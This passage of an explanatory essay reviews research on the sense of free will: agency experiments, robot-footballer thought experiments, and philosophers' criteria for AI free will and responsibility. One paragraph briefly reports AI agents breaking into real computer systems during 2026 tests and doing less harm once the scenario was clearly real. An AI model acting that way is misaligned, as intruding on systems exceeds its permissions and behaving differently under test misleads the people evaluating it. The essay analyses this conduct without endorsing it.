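The brain's record of who did what might be the useful part, and the feeling only a by-product. We can't settle this from the timing of the feeling, but we might be able to with hypnosis. A hypnotised person whose arm rises after a suggestion often knows it is about to rise, yet doesn't feel she is raising it. Researchers could ask hypnotised people to choose repeatedly between two buttons, one of which paid more, with and without the suggestion that their finger was moving by itself. If they learned which button was better equally fast in both cases, feeling that they had pressed it would seem to add little to this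 kind of learning.

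## Whether feeling free changes what people do

The five accounts disagree about what would happen to a footballer who no longer felt free but could see, think and move as well as before.

| Account | What should change |
|---|---|
| Feeling free comes from weighing options | Very little, if she still compares the pass with the shot. If McCarthy is right, she might fail to notice that she has too few options. |
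| It comes from not knowing one's own choice | Nothing in particular. The account implies that telling her what she will do would weaken the feeling, but not that her play would suffer. |
| It helps people learn and correct one another | She would learn less from "You should have shot!" |
| It evolved for self-control and life in groups | She would give in to temptation more often and accept less blame. |
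| It plays no part in causing action | The pass itself would be the same. Wegner thought the feeling helps people remember what they did, so later choices might differ. |

She might instead stop believing in free will but still feel free during matches. Most of the accounts give no reason to expect this to change what she does. The exception is the account based on life in groups, because a player who thinks nobody can help what they do may see less point in resisting the urge to kick a defender.

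### Measuring the sense of agency by timing

People may claim less control than they felt, for example to avoid blame. Many researchers therefore measure the sense of agency indirectly, using an effect called intentional binding. When people do something on purpose, the action and its result seem closer together in time than they are.

In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002), Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras asked nine people to watch a clock hand and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. In some rounds the key press or tone happened alone, and in others the tone followed the key press by a quarter of a second. They also made people's hands twitch by sending magnetic pulses into the brain, then played the tone. As a check, they aimed the magnet at a different part of the brain, so people heard it click but did not move.

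| What came before the tone | Shift in when it seemed to happen | Shift in when the tone seemed to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| Twitch caused by the magnet | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Click of the magnet | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

The key press and the tone seemed 61 milliseconds closer together than they would have otherwise, while the twitch and the tone seemed 58 milliseconds further apart.

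Researchers disagree about whether this effect measures agency. People know when they are about to press a key but don't expect the twitch, which might explain the difference. In a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, the tone seemed to come 97 milliseconds early when it always followed the key press by 250 milliseconds. When the delay varied from one press to the next, a tone that came after 250 milliseconds seemed only 32 milliseconds early. People caused the tone in both cases, so much of the effect depends on what they expect.

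Other experiments suggest that people don't need to act for binding to occur. In 2012, Marc Buehner found that the interval also seemed shorter when a machine pressed the button. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to show people a hand pressing a button while their own hands stayed still, and found as much binding as when people pressed it themselves. People may simply perceive causes and their effects as closer together in time. Kong adds that binding often doesn't correlate with how much control people say they felt.

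So a short interval alone is poor evidence that someone felt like the author of an action. A difference in binding between two conditions is better evidence when people cause the same result, after the same delays, in both.

### Acting under orders

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they thought were severe electric shocks if an experimenter told them to. People who have harmed others often say that they were only obeying orders. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether orders change how an action feels to the person doing it.

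Women sat in pairs, facing each other across a table. One woman could press a key to earn a small sum by taking money from the other or, in some pairs, by giving her a painful shock. A second key did no harm and earned nothing. Either key produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and she estimated the delay. In one condition, she chose freely while the experimenter looked away. In the other, the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press. The women then swapped roles, so each knew what it was like to be the victim.

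| Measure | Free choice | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated delay, first experiment | 370 ms | 437 ms |
| Average estimated delay, second experiment | 366 ms | 424.5 ms |
| How responsible they felt, second experiment | 87% | 35% |

The women's estimates under orders were about the same as when the experimenter pressed their finger down. But they felt less responsible when somebody else moved their finger (only 18 per cent) than when they obeyed an order, so obeying did not feel entirely like being moved. Orders to do no harm lengthened the estimates just as much, which makes it less likely that the women were simply distancing themselves from something they felt guilty about.

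In the first experiment, the free choices always came before the orders, so the women's estimates might have drifted as the session went on. *Only giving orders?*, a follow-up, reports the same difference whether or not people could predict the orders. The ratings also match the estimates, which makes it more likely that the sense of agency fell. But the two measures don't always match. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a computer gave the orders to 27 students. The students said they had less control under orders whether the sound that followed was pleasant or unpleasant, but their estimates under orders were shorter for pleasant sounds.

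Caspar and colleagues suggest that a weaker sense of agency may help explain why people obey. Their experiment couldn't test this, because the orders themselves weakened the feeling and the participants had no real opportunity to disobey. To test it, researchers would have to weaken the feeling in some other way and then see whether people obeyed more often.

### Having control and registering it

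Experiments on animals come closer to showing that a sense of control affects later behaviour. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end the shock for both by pressing a panel, while the other could do nothing to stop it. Later, all the dogs could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, as did dogs that had received no shocks, but the dogs that had no control failed to learn.

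Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, define control by comparing two probabilities. One is the probability that the shock ends if the animal does something, and the other is the probability that it ends if the animal doesn't:

- The animal has control if P(shock ends | it acts) ≠ P(shock ends | it does not act).

Suppose a shock has a 90 per cent chance of ending within a second if the dog presses the panel, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The dog then has control over the shock. If the chance is 30 per cent either way, the dog has no control, even though the shock will sometimes end just after a press. To tell these cases apart, the dog has to be sensitive to how often the shock ends when it doesn't press. This sensitivity resembles, in a simpler form, the footballer's thought that a shot would have turned out differently.

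Seligman and Maier originally thought that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. They predicted that an early experience of control would keep dogs from becoming helpless after later shocks they could not control, and an experiment confirmed this. But their theory did not explain why the helplessness wore off after two or three days, and it did not readily explain why uncontrollable shocks also made animals eat less and become more fearful. In 2016, they largely reversed the theory. They now think that long exposure to shocks makes animals passive by default, and that detecting control prevents this.

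The evidence comes mostly from rats that turn a wheel to end shocks to their tails. Uncontrollable shocks strongly activate cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, and blocking this activity prevents the later passivity. When a rat has control, an area at the front of its brain quiets these cells. In 2005, José Amat, Maier and colleagues temporarily switched off this area while rats had control. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they behaved like rats that had been unable to stop the shocks.

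Those rats had control and used it, yet they got none of the usual benefit. This suggests that the benefit depends on registering control, not just having it. However, the same area also calms the brainstem, so switching it off might have removed the calming effect even if the rats had registered their control in some other way.

Control also doesn't prevent all the effects of a shock. Rats with and without control release similar amounts of stress hormones, and both groups run less in their wheels afterwards. In people, *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* reports an effect in the same direction as the one in rats. But we don't know whether a rat feels in control, and a circuit could compare the two probabilities without any feeling. These experiments are therefore better evidence that representing control is useful than that feeling it is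 useful.

### When people lose the feeling

Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which they feel that somebody else is moving their body. One typist told the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor that her fingers picked up a pen but she did not control them. Kong points out that some patients also feel that other people are putting thoughts into their heads, so the sense of authorship can fail without any bodily movement.

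The typist's case fits the view that actions don't need the feeling, because her hand still did something useful. But schizophrenia affects memory, motivation and reasoning as well as the feeling of control, so if patients learn less from their mistakes, we can't tell whether the missing feeling is the cause. Results from these patients are also a problem for using binding to measure the feeling. In 2003, Haggard and others found that patients with schizophrenia showed more binding than healthy people, even though many patients feel less in control.

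An anarchic hand is one form of alien limb syndrome, which can follow a stroke or other brain damage. People with the syndrome feel that they are not the ones moving the limb, and they seem to be right, since they do not control it. In akinetic mutism, people are awake and not paralysed but hardly move or speak. One woman who recovered told the neurologists Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen that she had not spoken because she had nothing to say.

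In 2018, Ryan Darby and colleagues looked for what the brain injuries that cause these two conditions have in common. They collected 28 published cases of akinetic mutism and 50 of alien limb. The injuries were in many different places, so they used scans of healthy people to find which other areas each damaged place is normally connected to. The injuries that caused akinetic mutism were all in places connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. Those that caused alien limb were in places connected to the precuneus, towards the back. Injuries that caused similar physical problems without either condition did not show the same pattern.

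Darby and colleagues conclude that wanting to act and feeling responsible for an action depend on different brain networks. This supports the view that the sense of free will has parts that can fail separately. But patients with akinetic mutism lose both the drive to act and any feeling that goes with it, so their stillness doesn't show that the feeling normally causes people to act. The researchers also didn't measure whether patients felt that several actions were open to them.

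### Reading that free will is an illusion

It is much easier to change people's opinions about free will than their experience of it. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had some students read the biologist Francis Crick's argument that free will is an illusion, while others read a passage by him that didn't mention free will. The students then did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenter told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it. Those who had read the argument against free will let about 14 answers appear, and the others let about 10 appear. In a second experiment, students who had read statements against free will overpaid themselves for correct answers.

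These results made some people worry that scientists might be encouraging dishonesty, but later researchers had trouble repeating them. In one attempt with 621 people, neither a clearer text nor a better questionnaire reproduced the effect. Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, even found that people who had read a defence of determinism gave others fewer electric shocks. Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, instead compared people who already differed in their beliefs. In four studies with 921 people in total, they found no connection between believing in free will and behaving morally.

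*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It reports effects as *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Each experiment measured only some of the outcomes below.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (*g*) | Effect after correction |
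|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

The correction is for publication bias. Small experiments produce statistically significant results only when the measured effect is large, and researchers are more likely to publish significant results. The published experiments on antisocial behaviour had an average effect of 0.50, compared with 0.15 for the unpublished ones. There were too few experiments on cheating, conformity and punishment for those corrections to be reliable, but none of the three effects was significant even before correction.

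The materials did slightly lower people's stated belief in free will, by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who read them would rank about 39th out of 100 people who hadn't, counting from the least convinced that free will exists. A change in belief this small might not produce a detectable change in behaviour. Suppose that lowering belief by one standard deviation increased cheating by a fifth of a standard deviation. The materials would then increase cheating by only 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.06 standard deviations, and researchers would need more than 4,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. So the results count against the large effects reported in the early studies, but they don't rule out a small one.

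Participants may also be telling researchers what the researchers seem to want to hear. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* reports that people who had read a text arguing against free will still expressed less belief in it a week later. This lasting effect disappeared when the researchers kept participants from connecting the questionnaire with the text.

Two further studies concern learning and self-control. An earlier experiment found that people who read Crick's text slowed down less after making a mistake, as if they cared less about avoiding another. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* repeated the experiment and lowered belief in free will by a similar amount, but people slowed down as much as usual. *Automatic or controlled* also reports no substantial effect on people's ability to control their responses.

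Some evidence suggests that beliefs can affect the experience itself. In *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, people showed less binding after reading determinist material but reported as much control as before. Given the doubts about binding, the material may have changed how they judged time and not how free they felt.

### A game with broken controls

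Researchers can also take away people's control without mentioning free will. Tavernier, Wisniewski and Brass (2023), in *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games*, did this with 599 people in two studies. Players drove a car around an alien planet to collect parcels. At each fork, some could choose freely between two parcels. Others could steer, but an invisible wall forced them towards one parcel. For a third group, the keys did nothing and the car followed a fixed route.

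The 450 people in the second study gave these average results:

| Measure | Free choice | Invisible walls | Keys did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 5.63 | 3.60 | 2.83 |
| Felt responsibility (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 3.61 | 3.07 |
| Key presses in five minutes | 216 | 247 | 99 |
| General belief in free will (5 to 35) | 22.3 | 22.2 | 22.4 |

In the first study, players who had lost control were less inclined to say that the planet's inhabitants had free will. But the second study found no effect on players' belief that people in general have free will. So someone's sense of agency can fall sharply while their belief in free will stays the same.

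The key presses are more relevant to what the feeling does. Tavernier and colleagues describe them as falling with each loss of control, but in the second study, players who met invisible walls pressed more keys than those with a free choice, despite feeling much less in control. Only players whose keys did nothing gave up, pressing about 43 times in the first minute and 17 in the second. The simplest explanation is that they had learned pressing was useless. A robot that tracked whether its actions had any effect would also stop.

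### Testing the experience of open options

In all of these experiments, researchers changed people's control over results, gave them orders or challenged their opinions. No experiment changed whether people felt, at the moment of choice, that they could do something else, while keeping their real options the same.

A 1969 experiment by David Glass, Jerome Singer and Lucy Friedman comes closer. They played people bursts of very loud noise, and told some of them that they could stop it by pressing a button but that the experimenters would prefer them not to. These people generally left the button alone, so they heard the same noise as everyone else. Yet afterwards they kept trying for longer at puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. Having the option seems to have affected what they did later, even though they usually didn't use it. But they had also learned that the noise could stop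 if it became unbearable, and this reassurance might have helped them whether or not they felt free to press the button.

Researchers could test the effect of feeling able to choose an option separately from the effect of knowing it is available. They could ask people to choose repeatedly between two boxes whose payouts slowly change, and show them after each choice what both contained. A hypnotist could suggest to some of them that only one box will ever feel possible to choose, although they know they can open either. Before each choice, everyone would rate how possible it felt to choose each box and guess what it would pay. Another group would pretend to be hypnotised, to show how people behave when they are trying to do what the researchers want.

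If the hypnotised people guessed the payouts as well as the others but adjusted less after rejecting the better box, feeling that both boxes were open would seem to help people learn, and Pearl's proposal would have its first direct support. If they adjusted just as much, knowing about the other box would appear to be enough. Perhaps no suggestion could make a box feel closed to someone who still knew she could open it and was comparing it with the other. That would be some evidence for McCarthy's view that the feeling is little more than the agent's awareness of its options.

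## When a robot could be said to have the same sense of free will

Engineers can change how a robot footballer represents its options and observe what happens. Suppose the robot passes, loses the ball and tells a teammate, "I could have shot." Whether it has the same sense of free will as a person who says this depends partly on what "the same" means.

### Three meanings of "the same"

The robot might behave as the woman does, saying what she says and changing its play afterwards as she does. Pearl nearly accepts this as enough, since he said on the AI Podcast that a machine that fakes free will has it.

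The robot might instead have the same internal organisation. Something inside it would represent the shot as available, something else would record that the pass was its own, and both would affect what it did next. McCarthy judged free will by internal structure. He mentioned programs by the computer scientist Ken Thompson that play chess endings with five or fewer pieces by looking up each move in a table. Another program could compare the consequences of its moves until five pieces are left, and then switch to the table. By McCarthy's criterion it would stop exercising free will at that point, though its opponent would probably notice nothing.

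A robot could also be said to have the same sense of free will as a person if it had the same conscious experience of its options seeming open. Philosophers disagree about what would be enough to give a robot this experience.

Functionalists think a mental state is whatever does a certain job. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries normally cause and that makes people pull away, complain and take more care. On this view, a robot organised like the footballer in enough detail would feel what she feels, whatever its parts were made of. David Chalmers supported a view of this kind by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send and receive the same signals. She would go on saying she felt free, and it is hard to believe that her feeling would fade without her noticing. Critics reply that perhaps no chip could do everything a living neuron does.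 Functionalists also disagree about how much detail matters. A fairly simple machine might do if the robot only needs to match her at the level of options and choices, but engineers are nowhere near building one that matches her neuron by neuron.

Other philosophers and scientists think that experience depends on what living cells are made of, or on the work of staying alive, so neither the right behaviour nor the right program is enough to produce it. Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Verschure objects that they need to define "alive", or they risk replacing the ghost in the machine with "a ghost in the flesh". He agrees that experience requires a system that maintains itself and has something at stake. But he thinks a machine could be such a system, even one that existed only on computer networks, as long as the needs it regulated were its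 own.

Illusionists think that consciousness seems to have special properties it lacks. They would say that a robot had the same sense of free will as people if it had whatever makes people so sure that their experiences have those properties. The robot would need a model of how it makes choices that left it equally sure, perhaps even sure that its feeling was more than a mechanism. Repeating the right words would not be enough. Illusionists can still believe that people have free will, because the illusion they describe concerns consciousness.

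### List's checklist

List proposes that an AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions, which he thinks may need some fine-tuning:

- **Intentional agency:** It acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** It has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

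List judges whether a system meets these conditions by looking at how we can best explain what it does. He takes this method from Dennett, who held that anything we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is, by definition, an agent. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, so he treats a good explanation only as evidence of agency. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive, but having a licence is not the same thing as being able to drive.

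We have evidence that a system has intentional agency if we need beliefs and goals to explain its behaviour. Language models are a difficult case because they may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List cites a reply by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs would help a model predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times.

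The way we explain a robot's actions by its goals is evidence that it has alternatives. If we explain the robot's pass by its goal of scoring, we assume that it had several options, evaluated them against that goal and chose one. We also often want to know why a robot did one thing rather than another, as when investigators ask why a self-driving car drove on at a junction instead of stopping.

For causal control, two counterfactuals must be true. The robot's intention to pass controls the pass if:

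1. Without that intention, the robot would not have passed.
2. If it had had that intention in other similar circumstances, it would also have passed.

The exact state of the robot's chips fails the first condition, because the robot would still have passed if one irrelevant bit had been different. The intention therefore explains the pass better, even though the chips implement the intention. The intention would not explain a kick caused by a short circuit, because the robot would have kicked regardless of what it intended.

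This method does not give free will to a thermostat, although we could describe one as "believing" that the room is cold and "wanting" it warmer. List requires that a system be clearly better explained as an agent than not, and we can explain a thermostat well as a mechanical device. He says the same of a chess program, because we could describe it as a rule that turns each position into the next. But nobody could write out that rule for every position in chess, and an opponent who wants to predict a strong program usually has to ask which move is best. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the program's goal to state the rule, our description may still involve choice. So his criterion may include more programs than he intends.

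The three conditions are a criterion for having free will, and List warns against confusing this with the experience of free will. People with depersonalisation disorder can meet all three while feeling like robots. He argues that corporations can meet them too. A football club may want to win the league, consider two strikers and sign one of them for that reason, but few people would say that the club feels it could have signed the other.

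In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) deliberately replaces the feeling of free will with a mechanism. He counts an agent as having free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another at random. His example is an agent that drives when it rains, cycles when the sky is grey and walks when the weather is good. One sunny day it chooses to walk, but then questions this choice, for reasons it may not know, and picks at random between walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is. A robot could settle on a pass and then choose again at random in this way without ever representing the shot as open to it. Its final choice would be a matter of luck, even though the process looks a little like changing one's mind.

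### Verschure's test

Verschure's proposed Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA) would test for his six capacities of responsible autonomy. In his paper on the architecture, he argues that behaviour is poor evidence of autonomy because an advanced machine can imitate its outward signs. He supports this with Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. Watching a robot play is only seeing, and to find out what produces its play, testers have to change something inside it.

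They start by assuming that the system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. They then alter one internal quantity at a time and check whether the rest of the system changes as predicted and before the behaviour does. They also make a sham alteration, which should have no such effect, and check whether undoing the real one restores the system. If a machine behaves well without the predicted internal changes, Verschure counts it as a mimic.

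He states what should happen in terms of his own equations. For a robot footballer, it might come to something like this:

| Capacity | What the testers do | Sign that the robot has it | Sign that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Make its predictions about the match go wrong | It trusts its own model less, then falls back on quick reactions. Its trust returns more slowly than it fell. | Its trust never changes, or changes only after its behaviour does. |
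| Endogenous drive | Recharge its low battery | It stops looking for power and turns to its next need. | It goes on looking, or pursues only rewards that others supply. |
| Leeway | Vary how widely it searches for options | It has the most leeway at a middle setting. | It finds only one option, or its search becomes chaotic. |
| Normative self-governance | Turn down the weight it gives to other players' needs and expectations | Its choices change more than after a sham adjustment. | Its choices stay the same, so something else was stopping it from fouling. |
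| Diachronic integrity | Reduce how many steps ahead it plans | It holds to its plans less well, and recovers when they restore this alone. | It forgets its goal before acting, or never reconsiders a plan. |
| Experiential ownership | Secretly steer its leg | It registers the kick as less its own, and trusts its model less. | It registers the kick as fully its own. |

Having too much of a capacity can also count as a failure. A robot that considered only other players' expectations when deciding what to do would be a sycophant, while one that almost ignored them would resemble a psychopath.

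Testers can also remove part of the system, which engineers call ablation. Verschure predicts that a robot without the weighting for other players would lose self-governance but keep ownership. If testers corrupted the robot's predictions about its own movements, it should lose ownership but keep self-governance. Doing this to people would be unethical, so machines might provide a cleaner test of his claim that the two capacities are separate.

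People might make mistakes on the ownership test. In Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment, students who heard a well-timed word felt they had intended stops that a helper had forced. A fair test would therefore compare the robot's performance with people's, including their mistakes.

Companies rarely let outsiders alter the internals of their AI systems. Testers could instead work from the outside, for instance by creating a situation that should put two goals in conflict, but they would learn less. If they cannot measure the quantity they need to judge a capacity, the verdict is "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a failure.

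### Verschure's audit of current AI

In his paper on the six capacities, Verschure uses them to assess current AI, and finds it lacking in all six:

- **Decoupling:** A language model can work with more than its immediate input, but it does so through representations that training has fixed, and it doesn't rebuild them from its own experience.
- **Drive:** Its goals come from prompts and from the rewards that engineers designed.
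- **Leeway:** It varies its answers by sampling at random from patterns in human text, which he considers luck.
- **Self-governance:** It follows norms that its developers trained into it and can't revise them.
- **Integrity:** It can keep a long record of a task, but this doesn't commit it to a plan.
- **Ownership:** It has no process that compares what it intended with what it did and checks both against a model of itself.

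He calls this audit "diagnostic, not a benchmark run". He reasoned mostly from how the systems work, and did not alter them to measure the effects. Nobody has yet put any system through the whole test, although a report on his work by RUVID, a university network, is titled *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), or "A new method makes it possible to measure the free will of artificial intelligence".

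Verschure has partly assessed, from the outside, whether these six capacities were present in AI agents that broke into real computer systems during tests in mid-2026. He judged the agents deficient in drive, self-governance and ownership, and could not identify the other three capacities. As evidence, he noted that agents facing an impossible task rated what they stood to gain or lose at nearly zero, as if they had no needs of their own. The agents also did less harm when the scenario made clear that everything was real. Verschure concludes that they were conforming to the testers' framing of the situation and had no norms of their own. But many people would happily commit a foul in a video game that they would never commit on a pitch, and this doesn't show that they lack norms.

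His verdicts also vary. In the architecture paper, he predicts that a typical AI system with rules supplied from outside would fail on drive, leeway and ownership. Only drive and ownership are among the failures in all three of the audit, the analysis of the incidents and this prediction. He also says that his theory would be wrong if such a system failed on all six capacities, yet his audit finds that current AI falls short on all six. It seems best to treat the audit as a set of hypotheses for the test.

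A robot could also fail parts of the test and still feel free. The footballer didn't choose to need food or rest, and her manager may have told her to play for a draw, but she can still feel that she could pass or shoot. A player who doesn't care about the rules can feel this too. Drive and self-governance matter for whether we should hold an agent responsible, which is Verschure's main concern. Decoupling, leeway and ownership are closer to the sense of free will, but he sets aside what it feels like to have them.

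### A thermostat, a chess program, a language-model agent and a person

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and uses tools, such as a web browser, to do it. The table compares such an agent with a thermostat, an ordinary chess program that looks ahead, and a typical adult. Some of the answers are the authors' own, and the rest come from applying their criteria to new cases.

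| Criterion | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy: compares the consequences of its options | No | Yes | Yes, if the comparison really guides its action | Yes, except in reflexes |
| McCarthy: also reports or contemplates its choices | No | No | Yes, if its reports are about its actual choices | Yes |
| Lloyd: can model itself but cannot predict its decisions | No | Arguably | Probably | Yes |
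| Pearl: acts, and treats others, as though free | No | No | Largely | Yes |
| List: is best explained as an agent with options and control | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Verschure: has all six capacities | No | No | No, on his untested audit | Yes, he expects |

Much of the disagreement arises because these criteria test for different things. List's is for whether a system has free will, and Verschure's is for whether it could be responsible for what it does. Lloyd, McCarthy and Pearl all discuss the feeling of being free, though Lloyd's test is for whether a system is likely to believe it is free. So an agent could meet List's criterion and fail Verschure's without either of them being wrong.

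The accounts disagree most about the chess program. McCarthy counts it as having free will because it compares moves, while List thinks we can explain it without mentioning choice. It also does surprisingly well on Lloyd's four questions. It makes decisions by a process that a computer can simulate, it works out its own later moves as well as its opponent's, and it doesn't know its move until it has finished. It can't answer questions, but we could truthfully give the right answers on its behalf. Its success counts against Lloyd's test, since nothing in the program seems to believe that it is free.

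A language-model agent might try to predict its choice by running a copy of itself, but this would generally be no quicker than deciding, and the copy might choose differently if the model chose its words partly at random. The agent could then truthfully say that it can't predict its decisions.

Pearl and Verschure disagree most sharply about such an agent, which can complain fluently about its teammates. Verschure calls attributing agency to a system because of its persuasive words the "Gorgian fallacy," after Gorgias, the Greek orator who used rhetoric to defend Helen of Troy. Pearl might accept the complaints as evidence, but he would probably want more than fluency. He told Quanta Magazine that people can communicate meaningfully with a robot only if it shares their intuitions about cause and effect. A robot that blamed a teammate who had been nowhere near the ball would not meet this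 standard.

Many agents also do nothing until someone gives them a task. List doesn't think this rules out free will, and compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The sense of free will could also be dormant at times, as it is for people in dreamless sleep.

### What a functional criterion would need

None of these authors proposes the following criterion, which is a synthesis of their ideas and of the accounts behind them. A robot would have a functional counterpart of the sense of free will if it met five conditions:

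1. **It represents several actions as open to it.** When the robot has the ball, its planner treats both the pass and the shot as things it can do. If engineers deleted the shot from its options, it would stop considering it, even with the goal in full view.
2. **It does not treat its choice as settled before it decides.** It may expect to pass, but it goes on comparing, and it can still change course if the goalkeeper slips.
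3. **It marks its actions as its own.** It distinguishes a pass it chose from one that happened because an opponent knocked its leg.
4. **It uses all this in later choices.** After a failed pass, it considers the shot it rejected and adjusts how it chooses. If engineers erased its record of the shot, it would learn less.
5. **It reports these things because they are so.** It says that the shot seemed open because it did represent the shot as open.

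The condition about reports is meant to exclude imitation, and List's two counterfactuals can make it more precise. The robot would not have said the shot was open if it had not represented it as open. If it had represented the shot as open in another similar attack, it would have said so then too, at least if asked.

Engineers could test whether a robot footballer reports its own state or only talks as footballers do. They would secretly delete the shot from its options before an attack, then ask afterwards whether shooting had seemed possible to it at the time. A robot that reported its own state would say no. A robot that had only learned how footballers talk might see a gap beside the goalkeeper in its video of the attack and say yes. The engineers would have to word the question carefully, because "Could you have shot?" is about what the robot was able to do rather than what seemed possible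 to it.

Being able to report a sense of free will is less essential than the other conditions. A woman who loses her speech after a stroke doesn't necessarily stop feeling free, and a dog might have some of the same sense without being able to tell anyone. An agent that can't report the sense may still have it, though we would lack the best evidence for it.

The thermostat doesn't meet the first condition, since it represents no options. An ordinary chess program meets the first two conditions in a limited way, but it doesn't distinguish moves it chose from moves somebody entered for it, or report how its options seemed. Whether a language-model agent meets the conditions depends on the processes that produce its words, so we can't tell from a conversation alone.

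These conditions may be too easy to meet. A programmer could probably write a short program that chose between two slot machines, kept both on its list until it had chosen, recorded the choice as its own, learned from what the other machine would have paid, and printed an accurate report. Hardly anyone would think this program felt free. One reply is that the conditions come in degrees. The footballer's sense that she could have shot affects her mood, her memories, her plans for the next match and her opinion of herself, while the program's record affects only its next bet. To have the same sense as she does, a robot would need one with a similarly wide range of effects, though nobody knows how wide it would have to be.

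People could still disagree about what a robot experienced even if it matched her in all these ways. A functionalist could conclude that it felt free, and someone who ties experience to living bodies could conclude that it felt nothing. An illusionist would want to know whether it was also convinced that it had an inner feeling. More tests of the same kind would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about what the tests are evidence for.

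Depersonalisation disorder gives a more specific reason for doubt. Many people with the disorder know, and can accurately report, that they have options and that their actions are their own, yet they feel like robots. If they also use this knowledge when they choose, they meet all five conditions without the feeling. Presumably they differ in some way from people who do feel free, and researchers could look for that difference. If the difference is in how the brain is organised, such as a signal that fails to reach other parts of it, engineers could add the missing feature to the list of conditions and build it into a robot. If the difference depends on something that only a living body has, a robot could meet every condition on the list and still lack what these patients are missing.

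## Whether current AI systems have such a sense, and whether they need one

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that some AI agents already have "functional free will". An agent has this, he says, if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without assuming that it makes choices. He doesn't claim that machines are conscious or that they have "physical free will", in which an agent's intentions would alter the chain of physical causes.

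Martela applies List's three conditions to two agents. One is Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things out of them. Voyager prompts a language model to suggest a task that suits Voyager's surroundings and possessions. In a desert, for example, it might collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. The model then writes code to carry out the task and, if the code fails, uses the error messages to revise it. Voyager saves working code for later use. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain this behaviour is to suppose that Voyager has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

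His other agent is Spitenik, an imagined assassin drone. If a guard blocked its route, we would predict its next move by asking which remaining routes lead to its target, rather than by tracing the currents in its chips.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, had already argued that language models can meet compatibilist conditions for free will, because they revise their moral judgements when the details of a dilemma change. Porter turned off the random element in the model's choice of words, so its outputs were deterministic. List broadly agrees with Martela, but rejects the division between functional and physical free will because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. List holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no superior physical kind.

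### Purposes from outside

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that AI agents such as Voyager differ deeply from living things. He thinks living things have purposes of their own, while AI agents currently act for purposes that people have imposed on them, even when they pursue goals their makers didn't want. In his view, having such purposes doesn't require living cells. He sees "tiny hints" of them in AI already, and thinks people could decide not to develop them further and keep AI systems as tools.

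Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency. In their view, a bacterium has basic agency because it constantly adjusts its behaviour to stay alive, whereas an AI system pursues objectives that somebody else specified. Full autonomy also requires an agent to set its own goals, have a good range of worthwhile options, and be able to criticise and revise its own values. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training gives the systems values they cannot question.

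Martela could reply that an agent can make choices while pursuing a purpose that came from outside. Voyager's designers told it to discover as many different things as possible, but they didn't tell it to collect cactus. Likewise, a footballer following her manager's orders still decides whether to pass. Shea could accept this, because his claim is about where purposes come from.

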